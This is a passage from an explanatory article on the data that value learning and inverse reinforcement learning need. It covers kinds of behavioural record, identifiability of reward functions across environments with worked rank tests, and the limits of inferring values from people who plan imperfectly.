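# Data requirements for learning human values: contexts, change over time and differences between people

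## What value learning is and what it asks of data

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person or a population values from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. The data may be actions, choices, ratings or answers to questions, and most of the difficulty is in choosing suitable data. Researchers infer values from data because writing down by hand what a system should aim for tends to go wrong. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that even small errors in a written specification can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at picking the right hypothesis out of a vast number, given suitably chosen data.

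A student has an exam on Friday. Over one week her phone and laptop record that she opened her course notes on five evenings and left them for videos on three, ordered fried food twice, walked to a café on Sunday and came straight home, and turned down a paid shift on Wednesday. They don't record that the café was closed, that she had promised herself to eat better, or that she spent Wednesday with her grandmother. A system that took the records at face value would conclude that she cares about videos roughly as much as about the exam, likes fried food, enjoys a walk and doesn't much need money, and some of that may be right.

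People often act against their own goals in daily life. Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, sent 236 people eight short questionnaires a day for a week, asking whether they felt a desire, whether it conflicted with a personal goal and whether they acted on it. The average participant reported about 35 desires, judged 14 of them to conflict with a goal, and gave in to 8 of those 14. A record of behaviour alone would not distinguish those eight acts from the others. Another diary study, *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, found a self-control conflict in 33.9% of 41,461 reports. The most common difficulty was getting started on something, most often studying, and a task that someone meant to start but didn't leaves no entry in a behaviour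 log. Both studies rely on self-report, and their figures don't carry over to graver choices, since breaking a diet is a small matter compared with acting against a moral conviction.

### From choices to numbers

A researcher needs two formal objects to compute anything from the student's week. The *environment* is the set of states a person can be in, the actions open to them and what each action leads to. For example, the student is at home on Thursday with two chapters unread, she can revise or go out, and revising makes a pass more likely. The *reward function* gives each state or outcome a number for how much she wants it, and is the usual, though crude, formal stand-in for values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each named value its own reward function and each person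 a set of weights for how much the values count. Two drivers can then agree on which road is safer and which is faster, but take different roads because they weight safety and speed differently.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and a description of the environment, and computes a reward function that would explain the behaviour. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, this differs from imitation, which tries to recover the behaviour itself. A system that imitated the student would learn to abandon the notes for videos on three evenings out of five. IRL tries to find what she wanted, which a system could then pursue in situations she never faced. More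 than one reward function usually fits the same behaviour, but that is a separate problem.

A simpler kind of data is the *pairwise comparison*, a record that a person preferred one of two options. Offer the student two plans for Thursday, revision at home (A) or a film with friends (B), and note her pick. The *Bradley–Terry model* ties such picks to scores. If the options have scores s_A and s_B, the chance that she picks A is

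$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

With s_A = 2.0 and s_B = 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the chance that she picks revision is 0.69. She therefore picks the film, which has the lower score, about 31 times in 100, so a single pick is weak evidence about which plan she wants more. Learning reverses this calculation and estimates the difference from her picks. If she chose revision on 69 of 100 comparable occasions, the best estimate of the difference is ln(69/31), or 0.8. The formula uses only the difference, so adding ten to both scores would not change the chance of either pick.

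Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same idea to almost any record of behaviour. They treat each one as a choice c from a set of options C, made with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model again. Add a third plan for Thursday, an early night with a score of 0, and the chances become 63% for revision, 28% for the film and 9% for the early night. At β = 0 all three are equally likely, and her choices carry no information about her values at all. The formula needs the set C as well as the choice, and whether a dataset supplies it depends heavily on the kind of record.

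### Kinds of record

| Record | In the student's week | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | She works through an evening of revision while a researcher notes each step | A whole course of action, taken over all the others open to her | Which alternatives she knew about |
| Pairwise comparison | She picks one of two plans for Thursday | Which of two described options she prefers | How strongly, if there is only one answer; anything outside the two options |
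| Rating | She gives a video 4 out of 5 | A degree of liking | What she would give up for it; whether her 4 equals someone else's |
| Survey answer | She ranks family, achievement and pleasure | Her values, under general names | How she trades them off in a particular case |
| Stated reason | She explains that she skipped the shift to see her grandmother | The value behind one choice, as she understands it | Motives that she doesn't notice or won't admit |
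| Passive log | Time stamps for notes, videos and food orders | Many ordinary choices, with no question to disturb them | Life away from the device, her beliefs, whatever she never began |

A demonstration provides more information than a comparison. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where a robot must learn to cross a room with a rug. One comparison, between two routes that both reached the goal, ruled out every reward function that favours walking on the rug but gave no information about the goal. One demonstration ruled out those functions too, along with those in which reaching the goal is bad or dirtying the rug is good. The extra information comes from the assumption that the person chose the demonstrated route over every other possible route. Nobody observes that set of alternatives, and the inference gets worse if the researcher gets it wrong. However, Sun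 and van der Schaar note that asking users of a chat model to write ideal responses is prohibitively expensive at scale, while most people can say which of two responses is better, so developers mostly collect comparisons.

Passive logs are even easier to collect. Steinhardt and Evans mention the trillions of data points in Facebook's logs in an essay on what goes wrong when IRL uses an incorrect model of the person observed. These logs also suit IRL because a company can store both the page a user saw and what the user did next. Videos and history books don't record either as clearly, so someone must first work out what the actions were. But online records systematically leave out parts of people's lives. A log may show a student reading course notes most days but omit the exam she passed and the internship that followed, which were her reasons for reading them.

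Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how judging a dataset by how well a model predicts it can mislead. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time but be wrong about what they value. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed. If the system assumes that the person knew the opening hours, it will infer that they like walking.

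Asking people directly fills some of these gaps. Surveys put values into words, though Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider them limited in scale because they need so much human moderation. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes a method that combines choices with reasons. Each participant divides a fixed number of points among policy options and writes a motivation for every option that received any. The method then reduces each motivation to the set of values it mentions. It assumes that people mention the values that influenced them, but the responses cannot confirm this for a given person.

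In practice, the choice of data depends a good deal on convenience. Armstrong (2020), in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, asked for datasets of more than a thousand people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances. The suggestions he received included eBay bids, election votes, online poker, dating sites, Netflix picks and labels people had attached to photographs. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought games were rather dull for this purpose when the score already captures what players want, and proposed games with aesthetic choices, such as building a house. All of these involve human decisions, but which ones are suitable depends on what the collector wants to learn.

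### Three possible targets

Someone collecting data on human values may want to know what people do, what they prefer when asked, or what they endorse on reflection. Economists distinguished these long ago. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on the preference data used to train language models, cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences.

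The difference between actual and ideal preferences has measurable effects. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate each of 52 news posts twice on a 100-point scale, once for how much they actually wanted to read it and once for how much they would ideally want to. They trained one set of models on the "actual" ratings and another on the "ideal" ones, then used both to recommend articles to new participants in an experiment with 6,488 people. The two sets of models disagreed for 2,504 of these participants. The "ideal" models tended to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the "actual" models tended to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Where the models disagreed, 52% of those who received the "actual" recommendation chose to read it, against 40% for the "ideal"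 one, and they enjoyed the article more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But people who read the "ideal" recommendation felt better off afterwards (3.91 against 3.20) and were more inclined to use the service again.

Changing one word in the question therefore produced a different recommender. But the experiment doesn't quite measure the third target, endorsement on reflection. Both ratings were quick survey answers, and saying what one would ideally read takes no more reflection than saying what one wants to read now. To measure endorsement on reflection, researchers would need to give people time and accurate information about the options, and perhaps ask them again once they had lived with the result.

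What counts as good data depends on the target. For predicting what people do, the best source is a log of ordinary life, recorded without interrupting them with questions, and it should include the student's fried food without comment. For learning what she prefers when asked, the options have to be clear and comparable, and the setting matters less. If the target is what she endorses, the meal she orders when tired is a poor guide unless the record also shows that she regretted it, which is roughly what the questionnaires of Dück and colleagues captured. A dataset can be excellent for one of these purposes and misleading for another, and nobody can detect the mismatch from the file alone, so the collector has to name the target before collecting. This is especially important for the ambitious version of value learning, in which an AI system maximises whatever function it has learned. Much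 IRL research only needs to reproduce competent behaviour, so data that predict what people do are enough.

### "Data for IRL" and the objections to it

Jan Wehner addressed the general question in *Data for IRL: What is needed to learn human values?*, posted on 3 October 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum widely read in AI safety. He wrote the post during a summer research programme of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, as a summary of a longer document. He said that hardly anyone apart from Steinhardt and Evans had thought about data for IRL. He approached the question in two ways.

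One way to work out what data is needed is to start from the ways inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fails. It can fail because the person plans badly in a systematic way, because they plan well from false beliefs, or because the record contains too little information. In one of Wehner's examples, the recorded path stops so early that the person could have been heading for a reward in any of six places. In another, an agent fetches a key from one corner of a room and uses it to open a chest in another corner. If the data omit whether the agent is holding the key, a standard algorithm, Maximum Entropy IRL, infers some reward along the way. A variant called Maximum Causal Entropy IRL handled this case much better, but Wehner doesn't think it solves the problem of missing features in general. He supports this half of the argument with theoretical examples and some experiments.

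The other route starts from what values are like:

- Values depend on context, meaning the features of a situation that decide which values apply and how much each weighs. Freedom matters in an argument about Covid-19 measures and hardly arises in one about nuclear disarmament. A dataset therefore needs many different contexts, with enough data in each.
- Values change over time. Nobody would want a powerful AI with the values of 1522, so collection has to continue.
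- People don't always act on their values. Social norms, temptation and manipulation also steer them, which calls for richer models of decision-making and more data to fit those models.
- People share many values, so data about others can help when there is little about one person.
- People also differ. A programmer in Silicon Valley and a farmer in India would each lose out if a system learned only from the other.

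Wehner says the conclusions about data in this half are "based on armchair reasoning", and they are correspondingly imprecise. One requirement is data from "many diverse contexts", with no indication of how many, or of how one would notice that there were too few. The requirements also conflict, since the more people have in common, the fewer of them a collector needs to ask. The list is best read as a set of hypotheses, most of them plausible, that still need to be tested and quantified.

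In the comments, a reader named Erik advised Wehner to separate the obstacles that could make IRL fail from those that ordinary effort would overcome. He thought bad planning and people not knowing everything the AI knows belonged in the first group, but context dependence did not seem crucial to him. He reasoned that some failures show up in normal testing and get fixed, while a reward function learned from mistaken people might look fine at first and go wrong later. He was sceptical of IRL in general and expected other kinds of feedback, such as preference comparisons, to work better.

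Wehner largely agreed. He called planning and ignorance the hardest and most informative problems, and asked whether models of decision-making from cognitive psychology might help. Erik thought that approach would be very hard, and suggested first finding out how much damage a slightly wrong model of human planning would do. Another commenter argued that nobody can know which data to gather without a better idea of what the AI should be doing. Wehner conceded that focusing too much on gathering data now would be a mistake. He wrote that thinking about data was useful mostly for finding the challenges that algorithms must meet, or for discovering that IRL can't meet them.

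Erik's preference for comparisons has proved a good prediction of practice, but comparisons no longer seem to avoid the data problem. Sun and van der Schaar class the main methods for training language models on comparisons as forms of IRL, because they too infer an objective from human feedback. A person who compares two options can also be just as misinformed as a person who acts, and still answers in a particular context on a particular date.

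His ranking of the obstacles is harder to dismiss, because collecting data from more contexts does not correct a false belief that people hold in all of them. But he worries less about context because he expects testing to expose the failure. That works only if someone tests the model in contexts kept out of its training data, and a collector who sampled a single context has no others to use for testing.

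## Checking whether the data can reveal a person's values at all

Collecting data in a single environment leaves nothing to test on. A more basic drawback is that many different reward functions will fit the data equally well, however much is collected. Human error doesn't cause this problem, and the problem is easiest to see without it, so assume for now that the student plans well and has true beliefs. The values of someone who plans badly are even harder to infer. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one candidate, apart from harmless differences such as the same constant added to every reward.

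### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose the student moves between two places, the library and her home, and at each step she can stay or switch. After watching her for a long time, a researcher knows her *policy*, written π(a|s), which is the probability that she takes action a in state s. In the library she stays 80% of the time, and at home she sets out for the library 80% of the time. The researcher also knows T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The student values a reward one step away γ times as much as a reward now, where γ, her *discount factor*, is 0.9.

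Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for all the reward functions that would explain such a policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same result:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

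Here λ measures how loosely she follows her rewards (it is 1/β in the formula of Jeon and colleagues), and v is the *value function*, the total reward she can expect from each state onwards. By the theorem, whatever numbers we choose for v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy, and the formula gives it. We therefore can't learn r by watching her, because her behaviour doesn't show which v is hers.

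With λ = 1, two choices of v give these rewards:

| Choice of v | Stay in library | Leave library | Stay at home | Set out from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both places | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 1.54 in the library, 0 at home | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

In the first row, her rewards depend on what she does, and she likes setting out from home and dislikes leaving the library. In the second row, they depend only on where she is, and the library is worth 1.54 more than home. Both sets of rewards reproduce her 80% exactly.

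The rows predict different behavior when something changes. Suppose she knows that the buses from home have stopped running, so setting out now leaves her at home. If the first row is right, she will still set out 80% of the time, because she likes setting out. If the second is right, staying and setting out are equally good, and she will do each half the time. Other choices of v predict every rate of setting out between 0 and 100%.

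Cao and colleagues explain the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers are missing. The student has four rewards and her policy gives two independent numbers, so two are missing. One is the harmless constant. The other is the difference in v between the library and home, which determines what she does when the buses stop.

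A person's behaviour reflects both how much they like something now and how much they like what it leads to, and observing them in only one environment can't separate the two, however much data we collect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this problem to the model itself, since no estimation method could avoid it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to more general spaces.

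Algorithms still return a single reward function. Cao and colleagues point out that Maximum Entropy IRL in effect treats the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person is short-sighted. For the student, it would return the first row of the table. This result comes from the algorithm's assumption, but a dataset's owner could easily mistake it for a finding.

An assumption about the person can substitute for the missing data. If a researcher assumes that the student cares only about where she is, only the second row remains (up to a constant). This assumption can be partly checked, because her behaviour in the library and her behaviour at home each imply a difference in v. Both come to 1.54. If she had stayed in the library 95% of the time but set out from home only 60% of the time, the two figures would have been 3.27 and 0.45, and no reward that depends on place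 alone would fit. Agreement between the figures doesn't prove the assumption, though, since the first row fits just as well.

### The same person under different conditions

The stopped buses also show the way out. If the researcher observes the student after the change and finds that she sets out half the time, the difference in v has to be 1.54 and the second row is right. The formula must give the same r in both environments, and setting the two expressions equal produces a set of equations for the unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough when these equations leave nothing open except a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a test that a computer can run:

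$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

T¹ and T² are the transition matrices of the two environments, with a pair of blocks for each action; I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and therefore of independent equations. There are 2|S| unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. Adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains and the target rank is 2|S| − 1. If the rank is lower, the reward is not identifiable. For the student with and without buses, the matrix has four rows, one of which is a combination of the others, so its rank is 3, as required for two states.

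The test needs the states, the actions and what each action leads to, but no data on behaviour, so a collector can run it on a plan before recruiting anyone. Rolland and colleagues tried it on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. Two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move went astray also passed. These results suggest that environments whose differences are unstructured will usually pass. Real environments have structure, however, and some kinds of structure make the test fail.

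Rolland and colleagues note that both data sources can come from one person whose environment changes over time, provided she adapts to the change and her reward stays the same. A year of location data that spans a bus strike can therefore settle questions that ten years of undisturbed commuting cannot, but only if someone recorded the strike. The condition that her reward stays the same is hard to meet, since a change of situation can also change which values apply.

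Some environments reveal more about a person's values than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward taught in one grid worked in both, but teaching only in the other left an ambiguity that could cause failures in the first. Even someone who can collect data in only one environment therefore has reason to compare the candidates.

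### A test simple enough to do by hand

Changing the person's patience can work as well as changing the surroundings. If the same environment is observed under two different discount factors, with the same reward, the test of Rolland and colleagues shrinks to

$$\text{rank}(D) = |S|-1$$

To build D, take the transition matrix of one action, subtract the matrix of each other action in turn, and stack the results on top of one another. The student has only two actions, so her D is a single difference. Staying leaves her where she is and switching swaps the two places:

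$$T_{\text{stay}}-T_{\text{switch}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1. With two states, |S| − 1 is also 1, and the test passes.

If the student values being in the library, reducing her patience, γ, from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the journey less worthwhile, and she sets out 68% of the time instead of 80%. If she values setting out itself, she gets that reward at once and still sets out 80% of the time. The two rows of the earlier table now give different predictions.

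This is the harder remedy to use in practice. A collector would need two people with the same rewards and different patience, or one person whose patience changes while nothing else does, and would need to know both discount factors. The test also assumes that people discount at a constant rate, but a large body of behavioural research cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines what behaviour reveals in that case.

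### Things the person cannot influence

Now add the weather. It is either dry or wet, and at each step it stays as it was with probability 0.7, whatever the student does. There are four states: library and home in dry weather, then library and home in wet weather. The difference between staying and switching becomes

$$T_{\text{stay}}-T_{\text{switch}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.7&-0.7&0.3&-0.3\\-0.7&0.7&-0.3&0.3\\0.3&-0.3&0.7&-0.7\\-0.3&0.3&-0.7&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

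The second row is again the first with its signs reversed, and the fourth is the third with its signs reversed. The rank is 2, and changing the weather probabilities would not raise it. Four states require a rank of 3, so the test fails.

Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes a variable whose changes depend only on its own past, such as the weather, the reward can't be identified from any number of people, even if the variable behaves differently in each person's environment. This is because adding a constant to every reward received in wet weather changes nobody's behaviour. The student's choices can show that she likes the library more when it rains, because she can choose where to be, but they can't show how much she minds the rain itself, which she can't control.

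Rolland and colleagues list customer demand, wildfires and stock prices among the outside variables that other researchers have modelled. In a standard economic model of a firm's investment, with 400 states, the firm chooses how much to invest, but its productivity changes independently of that choice. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. Almost any record of ordinary life will contain an outside variable of this kind, so data collectors should expect full identification to fail outside artificial settings. Skalse and Abate likewise doubt that anyone will fully eliminate ambiguity from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains.

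Assumptions about the reward can again make up for missing data. In the investment model, the true reward was a weighted sum of sales, the capital stock and investment. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the search to weighted sums of those three quantities, the corresponding test passed and they recovered the weights exactly. Such recovery is guaranteed only if the list includes every feature that matters to the firm, and there is no agreed list of features for human values.

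### Passing the test with real data

The rank test is a yes-or-no check on exact numbers, and a collector has neither exact transition probabilities nor exact policies. Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace it with a margin. Compute the second-smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the equations are to losing another independent row. If the estimated transition matrices are each within ε of the true ones, the true matrix passes whenever

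$$\sigma > \epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$$

In the bus example σ is about 0.14, so the result holds as long as the error in each matrix stays below about 0.077. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. These samples are observations of what actions lead to, such as how often the bus arrives, and a behavioural dataset may not include them.

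Uncertainty about the policy can do more damage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which a person can be in either of two places and wants to be in the second. In one environment, she ends up in the first place three times out of four whatever she does. In the other, she ends up there one time out of four, except that one action in one place shifts the odds slightly. The two environments pass the rank test however small this shift is. But her choices have so little effect that they carry almost no information about her reward, and the exact opposite reward fits her behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. A system that learned this opposite reward would do badly in a third environment where her actions mattered.

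Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no answer with an angle θ between the two environments, the second "principal angle" between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves invisible. The angle is zero when the rank test fails and grows as the environments become more different. If the learned reward makes the observed behaviour optimal to within ε̂ in both environments, a system that uses it anywhere else will fall short by at most

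$$\epsilon = \frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_R\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where η and σ_R are constants of the problem. Going from an angle of 60° to one of 6° makes this bound 91 times looser. Their result for the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε̂², so keeping the same guarantee would take roughly 8,300 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and the constants tend to be large, so they are no guide to an actual sample size. They do show that a second environment which hardly differs from the first is a poor use of a budget.

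A small experiment supports this. Two simulated people with the same reward crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The researchers varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, from a thousand to a million. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind that neither person had faced. Because the simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, the experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about how many demonstrations real people would have to give.

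### Choosing the tasks or waiting for them

So far, the collector has not chosen the environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who faces a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task is θ + R, where R is a known reward that changes from task to task, and θ is a personal reward that stays the same and that the collector wants to learn. The person acts to maximise this sum. For example, a driver gets a known reward for parking a car, and also has a standing wish not to box in the neighbours.

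If the collector may choose the tasks, learning θ is a matter of bargaining. Give the student a choice between staying where she is and moving to a reference place whose reward counts as zero, and attach a known payment or charge to staying. If she stays, θ + R is at least zero. If she moves, it is at most zero. Suppose the library is worth 0.3 to her on a scale from −1 to 1:

1. With no payment she stays, so θ lies between 0 and 1.
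2. With a charge of 0.5 she moves, so θ lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. With a charge of 0.25 she stays, so θ lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each task halves the interval. After seven tasks it has a width of 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the truth. Getting within 0.01 therefore takes seven tasks, and in general the number of tasks grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because each task can carry a separate charge for each state and a single demonstration shows what the person does from all of them. The task count therefore somewhat understates the data needed, since seven tasks with 100 states involve 700 separate choices. Amin and colleagues add that a slightly more complicated version works by varying only the environment, without payments.

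The search also assumes that the person never answers wrongly. A student who follows the Bradley–Terry model answers almost at random when the charge is close to what the library is worth to her, and one wrong answer makes the search discard the half of the range that contains the true value. Anyone collecting real data would have to repeat each question several times near that value, which is where the search asks most of its questions.

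Matters are quite different when tasks simply arrive. In this version a system acts for the person, and she corrects it with a demonstration whenever its behaviour falls short by more than ε. The system keeps a region of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Every correction cuts the region through the centre and discards about half. Amin and colleagues show that the number of mistakes is at most

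$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

or O(d² log(d/ε)), where d is the number of separate quantities that make up the reward. With ten quantities and an ε of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes. They also prove a lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)): for any method there is a sequence of tasks that forces at least that many, up to a constant factor. In their construction the method errs on about half of the d quantities in each of roughly log₂(1/ε) rounds, or some 33 mistakes in this example. The truth for the worst case lies somewhere between these figures. Either way it grows with the number of things a person might care about, which the designed tasks avoided. If the person demonstrates single episodes rather than a whole policy, the upper bound gains a further factor of about 1/ε², or 10,000 here.

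The bound limits the number of mistakes, but a system can make few mistakes without learning the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration each time and make no further mistakes, yet learn nothing about what the person would want in other tasks. Amin and colleagues show that θ is determined once no possible task could produce another mistake, but a system that does not choose its tasks cannot bring this about.

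Scraped data are in this second position, usually without the corrections. Logs contain whatever tasks people happened to face, most of them familiar, and rarely record what was at stake. The student's refusal of a paid shift shows that her evening was worth at least the wage to her, but it shows very little if the file doesn't include the wage. A model may have low error on such a log only because the days in it resemble one another. Researchers designing a study can ask questions where the uncertainty is greatest, and a few well-chosen offers may be more informative than a long log, but somebody has to run the study, with stakes that the person takes seriously.

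A compromise is to leave the person's surroundings unchanged and vary only the known rewards, as an employer might by changing pay. This can identify θ if the available actions lead to varied enough outcomes. If every action leads to the same outcome, changing the rewards reveals nothing about θ.

### Predicting well without full identification

How much ambiguity about the reward function matters depends on the purpose, and Skalse and Abate note that it can be acceptable when the goal is imitation. A useful goal between imitation and full identification is to find a reward function that gives the right behaviour in one new environment.

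Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition for this. Suppose the data come from environments 1 and 2, and a system will act in environment 3. Every reward that fits the data will lead to optimal behaviour there if, and only if, watching the person in environment 3 would not narrow down the reward any further. In terms of rank,

$$\text{rank}(M_{12}) = \text{rank}(M_{123}) - |S|$$

where M₁₂ is the matrix of the first test and M₁₂₃ adds the equations that link environments 1 and 3. If the condition fails, some reward fits all the data and gives worse behaviour in the new environment.

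A learned reward often works in new environments even when the data can't identify the exact reward. In a grid of 400 states with a wind that nobody could influence, the reward stayed unidentifiable however many simulated people were observed. But after observing four people, each under a different wind pattern, the remaining ambiguity stopped shrinking and the learned reward worked under any other wind pattern. In the investment model, two environments with productivity shocks of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the firm's behaviour with shocks of 0.6. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also uses several environments, with a learner who places another player in each of them and aims for a weaker kind of identifiability than recovering the exact reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that even a reward learned from one person in a single environment carries over approximately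 to environments close to hers.

A collector can check this condition only after naming the environment in which the system will act. If that is the student's own town, with the same weather and the same choices, not knowing how much she minds the rain does no harm. But if an assistant could also arrange for her to spend the winter in a drier city, the missing constant would affect its decisions, and the collector could not get it from any record of her life at home.

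## Recording beliefs, options and pressures alongside each choice

So far the student has planned perfectly. If she can plan badly, a researcher has to infer her *planner* as well as her reward function. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns her values and beliefs into actions. The researcher sees only her behaviour, which depends on both the planner and the values.

### The same evening, explained four ways

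Suppose the student leaves her notes for videos on Thursday, and would do the same on every evening like it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π. Many pairs do, including these four:

| Planner | Reward for videos | Reward for notes | What a system serving this reward would do |
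|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Find her more videos |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keep videos away from her |
| Picks videos whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Picks the highest reward, but counts tonight's pleasure three times over | 1 | 2 | Help her to revise |

Most people would choose the last row, but all four fit what happened that evening. The construction used in the first three rows works for any behaviour. Any reward function can be made to fit by pairing it with a planner that ignores rewards and returns the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

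A second environment doesn't help here, although it did with a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. They also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, the person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which the system's shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

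### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the pair (p, R). Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying p to R gives the policy, and this takes very little code. No pair that explains the behaviour can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
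2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three kinds of pair in the table. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and is about as simple. The right pair therefore always has a rival with exactly the opposite values.

These steps hold in any programming language that can express the operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but they support this only with informal arguments. For example, the right pair would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest program for predicting a person might well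 compute her behavior from her wants and her way of planning. The right pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but no simpler, and the third step doesn't need the conjecture.

Learning values may still be possible despite this result. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which can't be derived from observation alone and concern what counts as a likely reward or a roughly rational choice. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient for learning values.

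Extra fields in a dataset also depend on such assumptions. If the student says she wants to pass the exam, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and a planner that makes people misreport their wishes would also fit it. Using the statement as evidence means assuming she mostly knows what she wants and says so. That assumption is reasonable but not always safe, since even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their values.

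### Assuming a model of the person, or learning one

Most methods assume a model of how people's values lead to their choices. This is usually the noisy rationality of the Bradley–Terry model, though some researchers build in a specific bias instead, such as short-sightedness. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, although the proof does not establish how wrong the reward function will be.

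Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. In the worst case, a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof, which applies when actions are continuous, changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and they doubt that this would happen in practice. Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

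$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

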